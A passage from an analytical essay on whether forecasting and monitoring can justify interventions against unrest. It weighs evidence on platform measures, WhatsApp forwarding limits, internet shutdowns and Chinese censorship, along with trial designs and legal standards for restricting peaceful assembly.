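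This pattern suggests that the measures worked, but it can't show how well. Views of false posts had been falling since July, three months before the first emergency period, and they jumped the day after the vote while the measures were still in force. Fact-checkers' ratings determined which posts counted as false and also triggered some of the restrictions Facebook used to limit their spread. The academic researchers asked Meta, Facebook's parent company, for more details of the measures but did not receive them. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that "we can't really say which one of them mattered".

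Facebook penalised pages and groups that repeatedly shared false posts, but not personal accounts, which started 89% of the widely shared false posts. A similar rule aimed at calls to violence would probably miss the angry posts by unknown people that can precede a spontaneous riot.

None of these figures measures violence. A crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, about a month after Facebook had begun withdrawing the measures, and critics blamed the withdrawal. Rosen called that absurd, arguing that many measures had stayed in place and that the attackers and those who incited them were responsible. The argument can't be settled with this data, because there was only one attack and Facebook applied its measures to the whole country at once. According to *Facebook reveals that massive amounts of misinformation flooded its service* (Abril, 2020), the company also reported putting warning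 labels on more than 180 million posts, but that count doesn't measure whether anyone was safer.

### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, so it has had to slow their spread without judging their content. In 2018, after rumours on the service contributed to mob killings in India, it stopped users there from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once. It extended the limit worldwide in 2019. In April 2020 it set a stricter limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times. It later reported that the number of these messages had fallen by 70%.

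A simple calculation shows what a limit of this kind can do. If each person who forwards a message sends it to m chats, and each chat produces q further forwarders on average, the reproduction number is

R = m × q

Suppose one in ten recipients forwards a message, each to as many people as the platform allows. Cutting the limit from 20 people to 5 reduces the average number of new forwards that each forward leads to from 2 to 0.5, and the message dies out. If the message is more exciting and four in ten recipients forward it, the same cut reduces that average from 8 to 2, and the message keeps spreading. It would then need about 20 rounds of forwarding, instead of seven, to reach a million people. If each round takes three hours, that is two and a half days instead of 21 hours.

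A cap on forwarding therefore stops moderately contagious messages and delays the most contagious ones. De Freitas Melo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from simulations based on public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The extra time could help officials correct a dangerous rumour, but the cap also delays evacuation notices and calls to peaceful protest. The 70% figure measures forwarding, not whether fewer people came to harm.

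### Internet shutdowns

Governments that expect unrest sometimes cut off the internet. Access Now's *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (2026) counts 64 shutdowns in 19 countries during protests and political instability in 2025.

India has ordered about half of the world's known internet shutdowns. *Shutting down social media does not reduce violence, but rather fuels it* (Rydzak, 2019) compared daily records of thousands of protests in India's 36 states and territories in 2016. During a shutdown, each further day of protest brought more violence than it typically would have with the internet on. Shutdowns had an inconsistent effect on peaceful protest. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) suggests that people who can't coordinate online switch to violent tactics that need less coordination.

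This comparison is weakened because governments may order shutdowns where they already expect the worst violence. Their motives can also complicate it. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, found that the pattern of Indian shutdowns fits the targeting of political opponents better than impartial concern for safety. Ananyev, Petrova and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Communication Technologies, Protests, and Service Blocking*, found that governments are most likely to block services when discontent is moderate, so places with and without shutdowns differ in ways that are hard to correct for.

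Schiller (2024), in the preliminary draft *Disconnecting Dissent*, studied internet shutdowns in Indian districts, where some residents near the border still receive a signal from towers in the next district. Schiller compared these places with neighbouring ones that lost their connection, in the week before and the week after each shutdown. Riots fell by 0.46 per place where the signal remained and by 0.21 where it did not. The difference of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.47. The shutdowns had no detectable effect on protests in general.

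The result also suggests why officials might believe shutdowns work. They tend to order them near the peak of the unrest, and riots then subside, as they would have anyway. However, the comparison included only places that had a protest or riot in those two weeks, so the outcome partly determined the sample.

In Myanmar, the army blocked mobile data six weeks after its coup in February 2021. Fertig, in *Technology of liberation or control?*, compared townships with more and less mobile coverage. Protests fell by about 25% nationwide, and by more in the better-connected townships, but there was no matching effect on violence. Later shutdowns had no significant effect on protests either. Some of the initial fall may reflect missing data, since a blackout makes it harder for witnesses to report protests.

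There is some evidence, however, that cutting people off from inflammatory posts might prevent some attacks. In a 2021 study of Germany, Müller and Schwarz found that attacks on refugees increased with anti-refugee posts on Facebook, mainly in towns with many Facebook users, and that this link weakened during local internet outages. But those outages were mostly technical faults, which people are unlikely to see as government censorship.

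On balance, shutdowns seem to suppress peaceful protest in some places while leaving violence unchanged or making it worse. If E is zero or negative, no forecast can be accurate enough to justify the action. Shutdowns also do economic damage, which a monitoring firm put at about $19.7 billion for 2025, according to Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026). They can also hide killings. Access Now reports 7,002 confirmed killings in Iran, as of 12 February 2026, under cover of the blackout that began in January. Even so, public support for shutdowns is growing in India, according to *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India* (Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis).

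### Deleting calls to act together

China's censors are more selective. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from a popular video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei.

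Censors removed posts that might bring people together to act, whether the posts attacked the government or praised it. Criticising the government did not make a post more likely to be removed. According to Lantern, an online collection of research summaries, the share of posts removed rose by 27 percentage points on average during bursts of discussion about events with potential for collective action, and fell slightly during bursts about policy or other news. *Dilemma of Criticism* explains that other scholars think the censors mainly protect the regime's legitimacy. The two aims often overlap, because the same post can threaten legitimacy and encourage collective action.

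These results are good evidence of what the censors fear, but they don't show that deletion prevents protests. A test would have to compare similar calls to protest, some deleted and some left up, and check whether a crowd gathered after each one. Censors presumably delete the most dangerous calls first, so comparing deleted calls with the rest without matching them would make deletion look less effective than it is.

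King and colleagues also found hints that changes in censorship precede government action offline. An outside analyst might therefore learn more about a coming crackdown from deleted posts than from those that remain.

### What preventing a war might save

Preventing a civil war takes longer than slowing a rumour but could save far more. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) simulates the return on preventive policies, using forecasts from conflictforecast.org to sort countries into stages of risk.

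In a simplified version of one conflict model, a country at very low risk has a 97% chance of staying there for another quarter and a 2% chance of moving to high risk. A country in the most violent stage has to pass through high risk before it can return to safety, and fighting often resumes during that period. Prevention makes a move towards violence less likely and a move towards peace more likely. Because it can avert several rounds of fighting, its estimated value is much higher than in models that count only the next one.

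Each dollar spent on prevention had a simulated return of $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence, and $27 in countries already at war. An earlier World Bank estimate was $16. The simulated returns account for false alarms by including the money spent on prevention in many countries that would have stayed peaceful.

These returns depend on the assumptions that prevention changes the chances of moving between stages by 10% and costs little more than $3 per person a year in peaceful countries. In support of the first, Mueller and colleagues compared countries with similar forecasts and found about 9% fewer conflict deaths after a government's budget balance improved unexpectedly by at least 1.5% of GDP. But funding such an improvement with grants would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya.

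At $3 per person, a return of $26 per dollar means benefits of about $78 per person, and a return of $75 means about $225. On this rough calculation, the grants would return about $8 to $23 per dollar in Chad. In Libya they would return only about $0.80 to $2.25, which would cover their cost except near the bottom of the range. The comparison somewhat understates the value of the grants, because they do other good and a richer country has more to lose from war. Still, the headline returns assume a cheap policy that nobody has yet identified. Spending cuts would not be a substitute, since the researchers found that conflict risk rose after cuts.

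### Why warnings go unanswered

The simulation also assumes that governments can choose targets from monthly forecasts and start work within a quarter. In practice they are often much slower. Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, give several reasons:

- Wars already under way take up the money and attention, and humanitarian agencies alone were $32 billion short in 2025.
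- Few organisations have agreed in advance what level of risk should trigger a response, or who should lead it.
- The people and equipment needed for a quick response are often not in place.
- A system may detect rising violence without explaining its cause, which leaves officials unsure what to do.

Existing warning systems also focus on the wrong countries. Monnier and colleagues report that these systems concentrate on about 40 fragile states, but Mueller and colleagues found that 77% of high-risk countries with recent violence were not on the World Bank and IMF's official list of fragile states.

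Practitioners are well aware of the problem. At a 2025 meeting in Germany, they asked whether early warning was still feasible in an era of "perpetual crises", according to CCEW's *Symposium on Crisis Early Warning* (2025). The subject came up again at the Data for Peace conference in Stockholm in June 2026, which had 150 people attending in person and more than 1,500 registered online. The conference report, the Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, treats trust, accountability, political will and whom a warning system serves as harder questions than the data and models.

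An official may be right not to act on a warning, though, if four in five warnings about peaceful countries are false and the response would be expensive. Critics can't distinguish a sound refusal from neglect unless the official records the probability, the response considered and the reason for rejecting it. Agreeing on thresholds beforehand would also help, because officials would then have to explain any departure from them.

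### When a prevented riot looks like a false alarm

Suppose officials do respond, and the riot doesn't happen. Either the response worked or there was never going to be a riot, and the quiet night looks the same in both cases. If p is the precision a warning system would have without any response, then

observed precision = p × (1 − E)

If 12% of warnings would be followed by instability without a response (p), and the response prevents 30% of those cases (E), observed precision is 8.4%. A system with a true precision of 8.4% and a response that prevented nothing would produce the same record. If the response prevented every case, every warning would look false, and someone would probably propose shutting the system down.

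Responses also alter the data that later models learn from. A city might send mediators whenever a model estimates that the chance of a riot that week exceeds 10%. If the risk under certain conditions is 12% without mediators and 8.4% with them, a model retrained on weeks when mediators were present will estimate 8.4%. The city will then stop sending mediators, and the risk will return to 12%. Recording each response in the training data would help only if the city sometimes sent no mediators under similar conditions, because otherwise the model would have no data on what happens without them.

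Facebook's emergency measures during the 2020 US election complicated research on its algorithm. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers either to Facebook's usual feed or to one that showed the newest posts first, as Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that the emergency measures had meanwhile reduced misinformation in the usual feed. The experiment therefore compared the newest-first feed with one that had less misinformation than usual, and readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's algorithm was more benign than it normally was.

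### Trials that could tell

A warning system should begin with a silent period, in which it records forecasts that nobody acts on. Outsiders can then compare the forecasts with events to find p. If the system detected a specific threat to someone's life, staying silent would be hard to defend, so the rules should let staff report such threats and exclude those cases from the analysis.

Next, officials could choose at random which warnings receive a cheap extra response, such as a visit from a mediator. Places in both groups would still get ordinary policing. Because the choice is random, a later difference in riots between the groups would measure E directly. The forecast, the random choice and the definition of a riot should be on record before the outcome is known, and people who don't know which places received visits should count the riots.

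The main obstacle to a trial is the number of warnings it would need. If a riot follows 12% of warnings without the response and 8.4% with it, a trial would need about 1,100 warnings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rates in the earlier riot example, a hundred cities would take about ten years to produce that many. A trial that measured a more common outcome would need far fewer. If the outcome followed half of all warnings and the response cut that to 35%, about 170 in each group would be enough. Researchers could measure the spread of a false rumour or any injury at a demonstration, as long as they had good reason to think these outcomes lead to riots.

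Cities unwilling to withhold a service could introduce it in random order, so that every city eventually gets it. Each month, researchers would compare the cities that already had it with those still waiting. This comparison also accounts for events that affect the whole country, such as an election. Neighbouring towns should join at the same time, because people can travel to a riot in the next town.

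Platforms could test a single measure, such as a forwarding limit, by choosing it in advance and applying it in randomly chosen regions whenever a forecast passes a threshold. González-Bailón and colleagues doubt that anyone could have run a randomised trial of all Facebook's measures together, because the company introduced many at once in reaction to events. A single measure with a fixed trigger would be much easier to test.

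Trials of peaceful responses are feasible even in difficult places. In Liberia, Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014) randomly chose 86 of 246 towns for training in how to settle disputes without the courts. A year after the training, the chosen towns had resolved more land disputes and had less violence. They also had more extrajudicial punishment, which a study counting only riots would have missed.

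### Whether monitoring can justify intervention

The strongest reason to monitor is that early action can be gentler. When police learn of a threat as the crowd arrives, force may be the only option. With a day's notice, they can talk to organisers, protect a mosque or a hostel for asylum seekers, and correct a false rumour. Language models also make it feasible to check hundreds of reports in time. Publishing honest forecasts could also protect protesters. If a forecast put the chance of violence at 3%, a minister who wanted to ban a march would find it harder to exaggerate the danger.

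A protest is not in itself a harm to prevent, because peaceful assembly is a right and protest is often how people without money or connections get a grievance addressed. Only about 30 of the roughly 250 events in Britain in summer 2024 turned into disorder, so banning them all would have stopped about seven orderly events for every disorderly one. A system designed to forecast protests, as EMBERS was, therefore predicts the wrong thing for users who want to prevent violence.

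The agency receiving the warning may also be causing the unrest. In Bangladesh, excessive force against protesters was the strongest predictor of the next day's protests, so the most effective response to a warning there might have been to restrain the police. A government that treats every forecast as a reason for more force could cause the unrest it expects. Warnings that also go to mediators, courts or an independent ombudsman would be harder to misuse in this way.

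Monitoring can do harm even if nobody acts on what it finds, because people who feel watched become more careful about what they read and post. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026), an advocacy article, gives American examples from across the political spectrum. In 2021 the Postal Service used AI tools to follow right-wing accounts discussing protests against lockdowns and 5G masts. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement sought contractors to monitor whether social media posts were positive, neutral or negative, and the State Department announced that it would use AI to examine the accounts of foreign students. The article proposes that Congress bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations.

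Such a ban would probably prevent few useful warnings, since average anger and similar measures of emotion have been poor or inconsistent predictors. Public announcements have worked best, and an analyst can find them without scoring everyone's opinions or keeping a file on anyone. Forecasts for a town need counts by place and day but rarely names, so an agency that insists on names is probably doing something other than forecasting.

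A good forecast can justify a closer look and an offer of help, but not restrictions on people who have done nothing wrong. Officials need evidence about the particular event before they impose restrictions, and in most democracies the law also requires it.

### Legal tests

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects peaceful assembly. A government may restrict assembly only under a law, for one of a few listed purposes such as public safety, and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. The restriction must also be proportionate, meaning that it can achieve its purpose, no milder measure would do so, and its benefit outweighs its harm.

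In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained in its General Comment 37 how the test applies to protests. Authorities should judge each assembly individually, and isolated violence by a few participants does not make the whole assembly violent. An unspecified risk of violence does not justify a ban, which should be a last resort. The committee also told governments not to block the internet in connection with peaceful assemblies.

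A statistical forecast falls well short of this standard. A 12% chance of a riot somewhere in a city is an unspecified risk, and even a higher probability wouldn't show who was planning what. Shutdowns fail at an earlier step, because a measure that doesn't reduce violence can't achieve its purpose. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* lets the government punish a call to break the law only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Few posts written weeks before a march would meet that test.

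Articles 34 and 35 of the European Union's Digital Services Act require the largest online services to assess the systemic risks they create, including risks to public security, civic discourse and fundamental rights, and to reduce them with reasonable and proportionate measures. A forwarding limit could be one such measure. The company would have to weigh the limit's effect on free expression as well as on violence, so the law doesn't always favour stronger action.

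Article 36 covers crises, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or health in the EU or a significant part of it. If the board of national regulators recommends it, the European Commission can require large platforms to assess whether they are contributing to the threat and to respond. Any measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the requirement can last up to three months and be extended once, by up to three more. The platform chooses the measures, so the Commission cannot use Article 36 to shut down a service. A riot in one city would probably not qualify as a crisis, and a forecast of one would be even less likely to.

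### From checking to restriction

The table ranks possible responses from mildest to most severe. Responses that would do more harm if the alarm were false require more evidence.

| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Staff time, and some intimidation if officers visit people | Warnings that do better than a simple rule in a recorded test |
| Public information | Needless worry, and free publicity for the event | A trial in which rumours or injuries fall and attendance at violent events doesn't rise |
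| Mediation | Small, unless organisers suspect that mediators work for the police | A randomised trial that counts violence and side effects |
| Slower resharing | Delays to lawful calls to protest and to safety messages | A regional trial that measures violence as well as reshares |
| Restricting an assembly | Loss of a basic right for peaceful people | Specific evidence about that event, and reasons why milder measures would fail |

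Checking the warning comes first because it takes few resources and improves later decisions, as the curfew example showed. Officers should use public information and existing contacts before they visit anyone at home.

Public information works best when officials have a fact to offer. After the Southport attack, false claims about the attacker's identity spread for days before a judge allowed the media to name him. The riots continued after he was named, so the correction came too late or was not enough. A trial could test how much speed matters by varying how soon officials respond to less dangerous rumours.

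Mediation has the best evidence of any response here, although the Liberian trial concerned land disputes in small towns, and the training took place well before any particular threat. It is still unknown whether a mediator who arrives a day before a march can calm it. Mediators also need something to offer. If the grievance is a fare increase or a police killing, officials may help most by reversing the increase or opening an independent inquiry.

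A platform that slows resharing should do so for all messages equally, for a fixed period announced in advance. If it slowed only the posts it judged dangerous, it would have to make thousands of political decisions quickly, and outsiders could not easily check them. An equal limit still burdens people organising a peaceful march, so it should end on schedule unless new evidence supports an extension.

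Restrictions on an assembly also vary in severity. Moving a march away from a mosque interferes much less than banning it, and banning one march interferes less than imposing a curfew on the whole city. Each decision should rest on evidence that a court can examine, such as a named group's plan to bring weapons. Officers can use a risk score to decide where to look for that evidence, but not as a substitute for it. Internet shutdowns are not in the table because there is no good evidence that they reduce violence, and some evidence that they increase it.
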